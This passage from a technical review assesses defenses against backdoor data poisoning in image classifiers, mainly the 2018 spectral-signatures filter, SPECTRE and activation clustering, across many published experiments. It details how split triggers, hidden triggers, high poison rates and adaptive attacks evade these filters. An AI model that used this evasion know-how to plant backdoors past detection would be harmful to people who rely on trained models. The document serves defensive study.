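For the single-pixel attack, the 2018 filter caught nearly all the poisons when there were 500 and none when there were 125, which fits the estimate of 170 reasonably well. The drop was even sharper for the clean-label attack with a small perturbation, where the filter caught all the poisons when there were 250 but only one when there were 125. These attacks still worked with few poisons. With no defense, that clean-label attack succeeded 86% of the time with 62 poisons, and the wave attack succeeded 91% of the time with 125.

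The 2018 filter failed against the single-wave trigger even at 500 poisons, although the network had learned the trigger well enough for 97.5% attack success. High attack success therefore does not guarantee a large Δ in the layer that the filter examines. Hayase and colleagues found that the direction separating poisons from clean images often has little variance, so other directions rank above it.

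Splitting the pixel attack weakens the signal because each group of poisons is offset from the clean center in a different direction. Suppose these offsets are perpendicular and each is as long as the marked cars' Δ. Two groups of 250 would then add at most 295 to the variance in any one direction, compared with 537 for a single group of 500. Three groups would add at most 197, just below the natural variance of 207. With the wave attack, however, the 2018 filter caught more poisons when there were two waves than when there was one.

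The filter's success also depends on the choice of classes. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes, the 2018 filter caught between 195 and 491 of 500 poisons. Tran and colleagues had missed at most seven of 500 in any ResNet attack on a single class. For the one pair that both papers list, ships labeled "frog", the filter caught 491 poisons in the later paper and at least 497 in the earlier one. A second pair, dogs labeled "cat", probably appears in both papers, but the filter caught only 423 in the later one, compared with at least 496 in the earlier one. Differences in the trigger or in training may explain this gap.

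With 125 poisons, seven of the nine pairs still reached more than 90% attack success without a defense. In those seven, the 2018 filter caught at most 15 poisons, while SPECTRE caught at least 118. None of the 2018 ResNet runs combined a well-learned trigger with almost no trace along v. At this count, the 2018 filter did better than SPECTRE on only one pair, birds labeled "dog", where it caught 94 of the 125 poisons and the retrained network gave the target label to 2% of marked images.

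Chance may account for much of the change in attack success after retraining in two of the tests, because each figure comes from a single training run. In the truck attack with 125 poisons, the 2018 filter caught none of them, and attack success rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. Removing about 190 clean deer images raises the poisoned share only from 2.4% to 2.5%, which seems too little to explain the increase. In the three-pixel attack with 125 poisons, the filter also caught none, but attack success fell from 62% to 35%.

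### Too many poisons

Adding poisons makes v easier to find, because ε(1−ε) keeps growing until ε reaches one half. But it also moves the class mean toward the poisons. If the two centers are a distance s apart along v, the clean center lies εs from the mean and the poisoned center (1−ε)s. The outlier score squares these distances, so the typical scores of poisoned and clean images stand in the ratio

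((1−ε)/ε)²,

leaving aside the spread within each group. The ratio is 100 when ε is 1/11, 4 when it is 1/3 and 1 when it is 1/2. Beyond one half, clean images score higher than poisons, and the filter starts by removing the clean ones.

Because each group is spread out, the decline matters well before ε reaches one half. For the marked cars at ε = 1/11, the centers were about five clean standard deviations apart along v. If both groups are bell-shaped, a threshold halfway between their typical distances from the mean misclassifies about 2% of each group. With the same separation between centers at ε = 1/3, it misclassifies about 20%.

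Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested poison rates of up to half the target class. The attack added a white 3 × 3 square near the corner of 500, 2,500 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from other classes and relabeled them as the target class. These images made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set, but 9%, 33% or 50% of the enlarged target class. Tamang trained a small residual network five times at each rate and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

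The result fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, even though the attack worked better at each step. The shift in the class mean predicts the final drop, which Tamang describes as unexplained. When the ratio is 1, the squared scores barely differ between the groups.

The fall from 0.934 to 0.811 comes mostly from how the scores are compared. Tamang replaces each score with its percentile rank within its class, then compares the poisons with clean images from all ten classes. If poisons fill the top third of their class, many clean images in other classes have ranks just as high, so even a perfect filter would score below 1.

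This is reversible. Let A be the chance that a random poison outscores a random clean image from its own class. The average rank of the poisons is then ε/2 + (1−ε)A, and the published AUROC determines A.

| Poisons | ε | Attack success | Published AUROC | Best possible AUROC | A, within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
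| 5,000 | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |

Within the target class, the score still ranked images well when a third of them were poisoned and failed only when half were. The same correction applies to Tamang's chest X-rays, which have two classes, normal and pneumonia. The published AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.894 as the poisoned share of the target class rose from about 4% to 28%, but the corrected value, A, stayed at 0.99 or higher.

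These networks reached about 77% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which made them weaker than those in the 2018 experiments. Tamang did not remove the suspects and retrain, so the results measure only the ranking.

At ε = 1/2, the poisons may still form a separate group on the opposite side of the mean from the clean images. Squaring the distances along v removes the sign that separates the two groups, but a plot of the signed distances could show two clumps. A person could then look at a few images from each clump to see which contains the trigger, though Algorithm 1 doesn't include this step.

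### When the assumed number is wrong

One of Tamang's X-ray runs shows how many poisons a filter can leave behind when it removes too few images. The run had 235 poisons, and Tamang flagged the 235 images with the highest ranks across both classes. Because the ranks are percentiles within each class, this flagged the top 5% of each class, or about 72 images in the target class. It caught 31% of the poisons, almost exactly the share it would have caught if all 72 of those images were poisons.

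Guessing a higher poison rate solves this problem only if the poisoned images rank near the top. In the truck attack with 125 poisoned images, none had one of the 187 or so highest scores. If poisoned images rank no higher than clean deer images, removing a tenth of the class removes about a tenth of the poisoned images.

Knowing the correct number of poisons also doesn't help much when half the class is poisoned. With 5,000 poisons, Algorithm 1 would remove 7,500 of the 10,000 images in the class. If the scores are close to random, nearly half of the remaining 2,500 would be poisons, which is enough to install most of the backdoors in these experiments.

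### How SPECTRE rescales the data

SPECTRE addresses the low-rate failure by rescaling the data, a step called whitening, so that the clean images vary equally in every direction before it searches for poisons. With that variance set to 1, ordinary differences among clean images can't produce more variance than a sizable gap between the clean and poisoned images.

Whitening raises the poisons' scores in the stretched version of the ten-point example, where both had scored zero. The clean points, at (±4, 0) and (0, ±1), have a variance of 8 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so whitening divides the horizontal coordinates by √8 and the vertical ones by √0.5. This puts every clean point 1.41 from the center and moves the poisons from (0, 6) to (0, 8.49). The top direction is now vertical. Measured from the clean mean, each poison scores 72, and no clean point scores more than 2.

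The defender does not know which points are clean and so cannot measure the clean mean and covariance directly. Hayase and colleagues estimate them in several steps.

Before the covariance is robustly estimated, the representations of the class are projected onto their top k singular vectors, with k at most about 100. The projection is needed because the known guarantees for robust covariance estimation require on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the dimension of the representations and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With d = 4,096 and ε = 10%, that is about 1.7 billion images.

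The next step is to estimate the clean covariance. Pairing examples from two halves of the data and subtracting one from the other removes the unknown mean. The estimator then searches for a quadratic function of these differences that varies more than it would if the data were Gaussian. It discards the points with the most extreme values of that function and repeats until no such function remains. A similar filter estimates the clean mean.

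If h_i is a projected representation and μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated clean mean and covariance, the whitened version is

h̃_i = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h_i − μ̂).

Subtracting the estimated clean mean instead of the mean of the whole class also addresses the cause of the high-rate failure, because the clean images then stay centered at zero no matter how many poisons the attacker adds. This can work only while most of the class is clean, and Hayase and colleagues did not test it above ε = 9.1%.

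### Scoring after whitening

The original score can still fail on the whitened data. In the one-pixel attack with 500 poisons, it left 118 of them in the class. The poisons varied widely in many directions after whitening, which pulled v about 36 degrees away from the line between the two centers.

Hayase and colleagues therefore use a score that combines several directions, called the quantum entropy or QUE score:

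τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q h̃_i / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, measured around the estimated clean mean, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data vary more than clean data should, and α controls how strongly. At α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is proportional to the squared length. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts, as in the 2018 method. All the main experiments use α = 4.

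| Poisons missed after whitening | Squared length | QUE, α = 4 | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisons | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisons | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisons | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Scoring by length works well when the poisons stand out in many directions, and scoring by the top direction does when they stand out in only one. The QUE score did at least as well as both in these three attacks.

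Tests that left out individual steps show how much the robust estimate contributes. With 125 one-pixel poisons, the QUE score caught none without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance of the class, and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate. Ordinary whitening caught a larger share of the 500 wave poisons, where the counts were 19 without whitening, 421 with ordinary whitening, and 493 with the robust version.

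The earlier argument that ordinary whitening cannot work concerns only the top direction, so it does not conflict with whitening's success here. After ordinary whitening, all directions have nearly the same variance, so QUE roughly measures the length of each image's vector. Poisoned images far from the clean center can still have longer vectors than clean images.

### What SPECTRE requires

The right number of dimensions, k, depends on the attack. If k is too small, the projection may lose the direction that separates the poisons from the clean data. A k that is too large makes the robust estimate inaccurate, because the projection then includes directions in which the clean data are far from bell-shaped. One clean-label attack needed k to be at most 55, while the two-pixel attack with 31 poisons needed at least 85.

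Hayase and colleagues choose k by running the filter with each possible value and rescaling the whole class by the covariance of the images that remain. They then take the value that gives the highest average QUE score, because the poisons should stand out strongly against the remaining data if the filter has removed them. Across the attacks they tested, choosing k this way caught 98% of poisons on average and never less than 87%. Fixing k at 20 caught 77% on average and none in the worst case.

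Even after the projection, the theory requires far more data than the experiments had. At ε = 10% and k = 20, it requires about 40,000 images before constants and logarithmic factors, but the deer class has only 5,500. The method still worked in most of the experiments, much as the 2018 filter works on data that do not satisfy Lemma 3.1.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proved the first guarantee for this kind of filter. (The paper also circulates as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*.) They assume that clean and poisoned representations are both bell-shaped and that, relative to the clean data, the poisons vary less in every direction. Let ρ be the distance between the two centers after whitening by the true clean covariance, and let ξ < 1 bound the relative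 variance of the poisons. If

ρ ≥ c √(log(1/ε) + ξ),

then filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε^m. The defender can choose any whole number m, but a larger m requires a larger c.

This condition is much less sensitive to the poison rate ε than the one in Lemma 3.1. When ε falls from 10% to 1%, the required distance between the centers grows by a factor of 3.2 under the lemma, but only 1.4 under the new condition with ξ near zero. Part of the improvement comes from assuming bell-shaped data rather than using Chebyshev's inequality. The theorem also requires on the order of d²/ε³ examples, even more than the robust estimate alone requires.

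The proof by Wang and colleagues covers scoring by the top direction, which missed 118 of 500 poisons when tested against one attack. This result does not contradict the theorem, because the attack's whitened poisons had high variance in many directions, which the assumption on ξ excludes.

SPECTRE also failed in some cases. In the three-pixel attack with 125 poisons, it caught none of the deer labeled "automobile" and one of the dogs labeled "cat". The retrained networks gave the target label to 35% and 67% of marked images, respectively. With 500 poisons, it caught 374 of the planes labeled "truck", but the 126 it missed still gave the attack a 58% success rate. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If so, better statistics at that layer would not help much, and a defender would have to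 examine an earlier one.

### From pixels to representations

The first figure in the 2018 paper compares 5,000 clean training images with 500 poisoned ones, both as raw pixels and as representations. The top singular vector clearly separates the two groups in the representations but not in the raw pixels. Length and a random direction do not separate them clearly in either.

In 4,096 dimensions, projecting onto a random direction typically preserves about 1/64 of the distance between the two centers. For the marked cars, that would reduce a gap of about 81 to little more than 1.

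The variance also explains the failure on raw pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. If these range from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves the image by a squared distance of at most 3. At ε = 1/11, the trigger can therefore add at most 0.25 to the variance. Ordinary differences in brightness add far more. If overall brightness has a standard deviation of just 0.1 across images, the variance along that direction is 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31.

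Tran and colleagues also ran their filter on the pixels without data augmentation, the random flips and shifts often applied to training images. The trigger then stayed in the same place in every poisoned image, but the filter still could not detect it.

Training teaches the network to classify a marked car as a cat, which requires one brown pixel to outweigh all the evidence for "automobile". The response to that pixel therefore grows as the image passes through the layers. Differences in pose or background among real cats do not change the label, so the network does not need to amplify them. By the later layers, the trigger can account for more variance than any of these differences.

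Near the output, the effect may reverse if the network mixes the marked cars in with the real cats. In that case, the best layer for the filter is one where the network has amplified the trigger but has not yet merged the two groups.

### Comparing layers

Tran and colleagues found that their method removed the backdoor when applied at many of the later layers. They chose the second-to-last residual unit because using it removed the most poisoned images on average, but they published no figures for the other layers. This choice relied on knowing which images were poisoned, which a defender would not know, so the 2018 results may be slightly better than a defender could expect.

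Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) made more detailed measurements in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*. They used six kinds of trigger to attack two types of network on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. At each layer, they averaged the representations of some clean images from the target class, then measured the angle between this average and the representations of other clean and triggered test images.

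The difference between clean and triggered images grew through the network, peaked in the second half, then shrank as the triggered images moved toward the target class. The peak was not always at the last layer before classification, which many defenses use. In one small-patch attack on traffic signs, the two groups were similar again by that layer.

Jebreel and colleagues also give a way to find the peak without knowing which images are poisoned. They search the second half of the network for the layer where clean images move most sharply toward the average of their class. The peak was usually at that layer or one of the two before it.

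Their own detector adds up the similarities at these three layers. On CIFAR-10, it caught 98% of triggered inputs and flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On traffic signs, it caught all triggered inputs and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Activation clustering, which divides the representations at the last feature layer into two groups, caught 97% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 but only 25% on traffic signs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of layer, because the two methods also use the representations differently.

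Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, found that no single layer separates poisoned and clean images for every attack. They included attacks with more than one target, such as the all-to-all attack, in which the attacker gives each marked image the label of the next class, so marked planes become "automobile" and marked cars become "bird". Because the layers at which the poisons stood out varied with the attack, their defense takes an unusually high or low activation from every feature map in the network and groups the images using all of these values.

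All-to-all attacks would also lower the poison rate in each class, making the poisons harder to catch for a filter that works class by class. If an attacker spreads 500 poisons evenly over ten classes, each class gets only 50, or 1% of its images. That is well below the estimated crossover of 3.3%, so the 2018 filter would probably miss them even at a good layer.

There is little evidence on how the choice of layer affects the defense. The 2018 paper reports its comparison of layers in a few sentences, and neither Jebreel and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues apply the spectral score layer by layer. A large difference in average angle does not guarantee that v will separate the poisons from the clean images, because the clean images may vary even more at the same layer. A direct test would run the 2018 filter and SPECTRE at every layer of the same networks and count the poisons caught, especially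 for the class pairs on which SPECTRE failed. It could also show whether the rule for finding the peak, which needs only clean images, picks a good layer for either filter.

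## Independent tests on other image attacks

Other tests of the 2018 filter have given much more mixed results than the original experiments. The filter stops many simple backdoors but leaves others almost as effective as before. For some poisoned images that resemble clean ones in the representation, it removes fewer than removing images at random would.

### A second test on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues re-implemented the filter to compare it with their own method, which searches for the strongest feature in the data. The test is not fully independent, because Mądry is an author of both their paper and the one that introduced the filter. The team trained ResNet-9, a small network designed for fast training, on CIFAR-10. They tested four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks. Two of the clean-label attacks combined the trigger with the perturbation of Turner and colleagues, and the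 other two used the trigger alone.

To measure the damage, they added the trigger to every validation image and counted how often the network still gave the correct label. A tenth of these images already belong to the target class, so a perfect backdoor would leave accuracy at about 10%. A fully repaired network should score about 85%, as the retrained networks did on unmarked images.

| Setting | Stated poison ratio | Accuracy on triggered images, before and after filtering | Attack success, before and after |
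|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9%, 31.0% | 87.9%, 73.8% |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9%, 13.6% | 96.4%, 95.4% |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6%, 78.2% | 50.5%, 10.4% |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7%, 13.3% | 99.2%, 95.9% |
| 5. Clean-label, perturbed | 1.5% | 75.6%, 85.4% | 15.7%, 0.8% |
| 6. Clean-label, perturbed | 5% | 41.9%, 85.6% | 58.6%, 0.7% |
| 7. Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 71.7%, 82.7% | 26.1%, 9.2% |
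| 8. Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 52.1%, 71.9% | 50.6%, 24.7% |

The filter repaired the network in both clean-label settings with perturbed images and helped in the two that used only the trigger. It was designed for dirty-label attacks, but in three of the four dirty-label settings it left a backdoor that worked at least 73% of the time. A rival defense called inverse self-paced learning brought attack success below 1% in all four.

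Khaddaj and colleagues also ran the published code for SPECTRE in six of the settings, and it did worse than the 2018 filter in all six. In setting 6, for example, the attack still succeeded 46.8% of the time after SPECTRE, compared with 0.7% after the 2018 filter. Hayase and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. SPECTRE may have done worse because it removes images only from the class it identifies as poisoned, so if it picks the wrong class, all the poisoned images remain. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 0.3 percentage points after SPECTRE, which would fit removal from a single class, whether or not it was the correct one.

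### What may explain the gap from 2018

In the 2018 ResNet attacks on single classes, attack success after filtering was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained on clean data. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the later results are so much worse, but Khaddaj and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

In some attacks, Khaddaj and colleagues put a fixed mark in the top left corner, either one black pixel or a 3 × 3 black square. In others, they used three marks, putting one on each poisoned training image and all three on each test image. Hayase and colleagues had split a pixel trigger in a similar way, and the 2018 filter then caught only 147 of 500 poisoned images. The three marks could therefore explain some of the failures, but Khaddaj and colleagues do not specify which trigger they used in each setting.

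The number of poisoned images is also uncertain. The paper defines the attacker's budget as a share of the whole training set, but it doesn't make clear whether the ratios listed for the eight settings are also shares of the whole set.

| Stated ratio | Poisons, if counted against a class of 5,000 | Poisons, if counted against the training set of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 75 | 750 |
| 5% | 250 | 2,500 |
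| 10% | 500 | 5,000 |

The clean-label results point to the smaller numbers. If the poisons in setting 8 were 10% of the whole training set, they would be all 5,000 images of the target class. The network would never see an unmarked image of that class in training and should do badly on unmarked test images from it, but clean accuracy was about 87%, as in the other settings. For setting 2, however, Khaddaj and colleagues describe the number of poisons as very large, which fits 2,500 better than 250, so the dirty-label and clean-label ratios may have different denominators.

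Either reading could explain some of the dirty-label failures. If settings 1 and 3 had 75 poisons, ε was about 1.5%, less than half the level at which the marked cars of 2018 would have begun to dominate the variance of their class. If settings 2 and 4 had 2,500 poisons, ε was about 33%, and a filter that removed only several hundred images from the class would have left most of the poisons in place. If settings 1 and 3 had 750 poisons, the failures there would be harder to explain, because ε would be about 13%, within the range where the filter usually works.

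Training also differed. The ResNet-9 networks reached 86% to 87% clean accuracy, compared with 92% to 93% in 2018. The dirty-label runs used Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, while the clean-label runs used no augmentation. Cutout will sometimes cover the trigger, leaving a mislabeled image without its trigger. This might make the poisons' representations less uniform and weaken the direction they share, and it would affect only the dirty-label half of the table.

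The layer that worked best for Tran and colleagues may also not be the best one in a different network.

### Poisons that never show the trigger

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested the filter on poisons that look normal, have correct labels and do not contain the trigger. The attacker makes small changes to images of the target class so that a pre-trained network represents them much like triggered images of another class, the source class. The victim then adapts that network to a new task, which in the main experiments was distinguishing two classes of ImageNet images. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, the poisoned network's accuracy on triggered source-class images was about 44%, compared with 99% for a network trained without poisons.

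For each pair, the target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisons, so the poisoned fraction ε was 11.1%. Saha and colleagues specified which class was poisoned and set the filter to flag the 135 images with the highest scores, or 15% of the class. It caught none of the poisons in eight of the ten pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the remaining one.

Flagging 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught 15 poisons on average, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching none. In those eight pairs, the poisons must therefore have been closer to the class mean along v than many clean images were. Removing the flagged images would have raised the poisoned share of the class from 11.1% to 13.1%.

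This result is weak evidence about whether training leaves a spectral signature, because the victim trained only the network's last layer. Training on the poisoned data did not change the earlier layers, so it could not amplify the trigger in the representation. Saha and colleagues also tried training the last three layers from scratch. This weakened the attack, leaving accuracy on triggered images at about 65%, but they did not report testing the filter in that setting.

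The result matters because many developers adapt a pre-trained network instead of training one from scratch. If they keep most of its layers fixed, they cannot count on training to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

### Image warping

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a slight, smooth warping of the whole picture as the trigger. In a test, 40 people misjudged 28% of a mix of warped and unwarped traffic signs, compared with at most 7.7% for earlier triggers. The attacker controls the entire training process, adds a step designed to make the backdoor harder to detect, and gives the victim a finished model.

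Nguyen and Tran point out that a filter for training data does not fit this threat model, but they checked for a spectral signature anyway. They projected the representations of 5,000 clean and 1,172 poisoned CIFAR-10 images onto the top singular vector and plotted the results. The two groups overlapped completely. They concluded that the filter could not remove the poisons, but did not run the removal and retraining steps. They suggest that older attacks leave a signature because a few neurons dominate the response to the trigger, and that their own networks have no such neurons.

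The attacker's control over training may matter more here than the warping. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) added warped images to the training data but let the victim train the network normally. The attack needed a high poison rate, 2% of the whole training set, to install a useful backdoor. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's representations, the poisons were separate from the clean images. Such a plot does not show whether the poisons also stand out along v, and Qi and colleagues did not report the filter's results on this attack.

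### Eight attacks under the same conditions

The main experiment by Qi and colleagues compares eight other attacks under the same conditions. Their paper also circulates as *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. Six of the attacks came from earlier work, and they designed the other two to evade filters that rely on latent separability. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisons in the target class, so ε was about 3%. The 2018 filter removed 225 images, or 1.5 times the true number of poisons, from each of the ten classes. The results are averages over three training runs.

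| Attack | Poisons caught by the 2018 filter | Attack success, before and after filtering | Poisons caught by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98.0% | 99.9%, 1.3% | 100% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 93.6%, 40.8% | 100% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 87.8% | 97.5%, 72.4% | 99.8% |
| Invisible trigger, different for each image | 63.5% | 95.3%, 1.1% | 100% |
| Trigger that works only on some source classes | 62.9% | 96.5%, 96.4% | 100% |
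| Faint second image blended over the first | 53.8% | 89.0%, 58.6% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive, blended | 13.3% | 76.5%, 62.0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive, patches | 10.0% | 97.5%, 93.1% | 0% |

The small-patch result agrees with the 2018 paper and extends it to a lower poison rate. Against the other five established attacks, the filter caught more than half of the poisons but stopped only one of the backdoors.

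The number of poisoned images left after filtering does not reliably predict whether the backdoor survives. About 55 remained for both the invisible trigger and the trigger that works only on some source classes, but attack success after retraining was 1.1% for the invisible trigger and 96.4% for the other. In the clean-label attack, an average of eight or nine remained, and attack success was 40.8%. Averages over three runs may hide large differences, since a filter can remove every poisoned image in one run and miss many in another. Even so, these results show that a test should include retraining.

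Qi and colleagues also used the silhouette score to measure how separate the two groups were. The score compares an example's distance from its own group with its distance from the other. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The small-patch attack had the highest score, 0.47, and the adaptive patches had the lowest, 0.09. Across the eight attacks, the share of poisons caught rises with the score, except for one pair of attacks with neighboring scores. This supports the defense's premise that it works to the extent that the network separates the groups.

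When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisons to 300, the filter caught every poison in the small-patch and clean-label attacks. But for the invisible trigger, the share it caught fell from 63.5% to 19.3%, even though a larger ε should make the poisons easier to find. SPECTRE still caught 99.7% of the invisible-trigger poisons, so the representation contained the information needed to detect them, but not along v.

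Qi and colleagues also examined these networks at a different layer from the one used in 2018. They used the representation just before the final classification, which has only 64 numbers in ResNet-20. Jebreel and colleagues found that clean and triggered images often become more alike by that stage, so the filter might have worked better on an earlier layer.

### Attacks designed to avoid separation

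The two adaptive attacks weaken the features that outlier filters rely on. They discourage the network from responding too strongly to the trigger, and they make the poisoned images differ from one another, so the images are less likely to form a compact group. Neither attack requires control over training.

As a control for the patch version, Qi and colleagues ran an attack with the same patches but without the adaptive design. The 2018 filter caught 62.7% of the poisons in the control and 10.0% in the adaptive attack, so the adaptive design, not the choice of patches, accounts for most of the difference. SPECTRE caught 94.7% in the control and none in the adaptive attack.

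The results also depended on the network. With VGG-16, the 2018 filter caught 59.3% of the poisons in the blended attack and 53.3% in the patch attack, while SPECTRE caught none in either. With MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, the 2018 filter caught only 3.3% and 2.7%, less than the roughly 4.4% that removing 225 images from the class at random would have caught. An attacker who doesn't know which network the victim will train therefore cannot be sure of evading the filter, though Tran and colleagues assume the attacker does know.

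Even under the adaptive attacks, some difference between poisons and clean images remained when Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the flat boundary that best separates them. The attacks became much easier to detect with around 1,000 poisons, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the countermeasures. An attacker who wants to evade detection is therefore limited in how many poisons they can use, but 150 were enough for 97.5% attack success with the patches.

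*Checkerboard* (2026) reports that its clean-label attack evaded the filter even more successfully. Spectral signatures caught none of the poisons while flagging 15% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and 19% on a larger set drawn from ImageNet. As with the hidden triggers, removing the same number of images at random would have caught more poisons. The attack also defeated newer defenses, including ASSET, which caught 25% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 but flagged 38.5% of the clean images.

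### Combining the score with clustering

Tamang tested high poison rates on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays to see whether activation clustering could improve on the spectral score. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect.

The combined score of image i is

g_i = ½ ŝ_i + ½ f_i,

where ŝ_i is the percentile rank of its spectral score within its class, from 0 to 1. The flag f_i is 1 if the image belongs to the smaller cluster and that cluster makes up no more than 35% of the class; otherwise it is 0. The limit is necessary because the clustering algorithm always returns two groups, even for a class with no poisons.

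| Data | ε | AUROC, spectral score alone | Poisons caught by clustering alone | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The combined score beat the spectral score in every configuration but the last. Tamang does not claim that it also beat clustering, because the paper reports the two with different measures. The published counts do allow a comparison for the X-rays at 28%, where clustering caught 99.5% of the poisons and flagged no clean images. That is equivalent to an AUROC of (1 + 0.995)/2, or 0.998, slightly above the combined score's 0.996, so adding the spectral score to clustering brought no measurable improvement in that configuration.

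Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 when poisons made up half the target class. The clustering flag was zero for all 50,000 images in all five runs, so the combined score ranked images exactly as the spectral score did. Tamang suggests that the two clusters were too close in size for either to fall under the 35% limit, but did not inspect them to confirm this. Tamang does not explain why the spectral score failed, but the failure is consistent with the shift in the class mean at that poison rate.

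The study also tested a stricter rule that flags an image only if it is in the suspect cluster and in the top 10% of its class by spectral score. In one X-ray run with 235 poisons, clustering alone caught all of them, while the stricter rule caught 145, or 61.7%. The target class had 1,449 images, so its top 10% was 145 images, all of them poisons. The stricter rule missed the other 90 poisons only because they ranked below the cutoff.

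Unlike the 2018 filter, clustering with a size limit can return no suspects when the data are clean. It did so in all five runs on unpoisoned X-rays and in three of the five on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. In the other two, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, about 3% of the training set each time, and Tamang could not explain why.

These results cover one simple trigger on small images. Tamang notes that the study did not include attacks designed to evade detection. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Qi and colleagues, clustering caught none of the adaptive poisons, which suggests that adding it would not have stopped such attacks.

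### Unequal budgets and unequal knowledge

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare because a filter that removes more images catches more poisoned ones, even if its scores are useless. For example, removing a fifth of a class at random removes about a fifth of its poisoned images. It is therefore more useful to compare each filter with random removal of the same number of images.

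| Test of the 2018 filter | Share of the target class removed | Poisons caught |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, hidden triggers | 15% | 0% in eight pairs, 8% and 55% in two |
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, six established attacks | about 4.4% | 54% to 98% |
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, two adaptive attacks | about 4.4% | 10% and 13% |
| Qi and colleagues, traffic signs, adaptive blended attack | about 20%, for a class of average size | 43% |
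| *Checkerboard*, CIFAR-10 | about 15% | 0% |

By this standard, the 43% on traffic signs is a weaker result than the 13% for the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10. The first is about twice what chance would give, and the second is three times. The same removal rule takes a larger part of each class in the traffic-sign dataset because it has 43 classes instead of ten.

The budget also determines how much clean data and accuracy the developer loses. When Qi and colleagues ran the 2018 filter on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it removed 15% of the images, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. In the tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, accuracy fell by a similar 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points in every setting. They do not report how many images the filter removed, but the similar loss suggests that it removed a similar share. If the filter did remove 15% of each class, and setting 2 had 2,500 poisons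 in a class of 7,500, at least 1,375 poisons would have survived even if the filter had ranked them perfectly. Its failure in that setting would then be due to the budget as much as to the ranking.

A test set can also make detection easier than it would be in practice. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. One of its attacks poisoned 592 examples, or 10% of the target class. The detection test used all 592 poisons but at most 3,000 clean examples, which raised ε to about 16.5%. The paper acknowledges this and sets the removal budget by the higher figure. If the distance between the two groups stays the same, the higher ε increases the variance due to that distance by about half, so v is more likely to point toward the poisons.

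A defender who knows the target class can filter only that class and keep every clean image in the others. Saha and colleagues ran the 2018 filter with this knowledge, and it still failed in most pairs. Qi and colleagues ran it without this knowledge, and it removed images from all ten classes, while SPECTRE removed them from only one. That difference mostly explains why the 2018 filter lost about 4.4% of the clean data in the established attacks and SPECTRE lost about 0.2%.

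Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, test their detector and eight others on twelve attacks and three image datasets. They discuss the 2018 method as earlier work but don't test it, though they do test SPECTRE. They tell SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisons, which a real defender would not know. Most of the other detectors, including their own, instead receive 30 trusted clean images per class, or 300 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The 2018 filter needs no trusted images, so a higher detection rate from one of these methods may not help a developer who has none.

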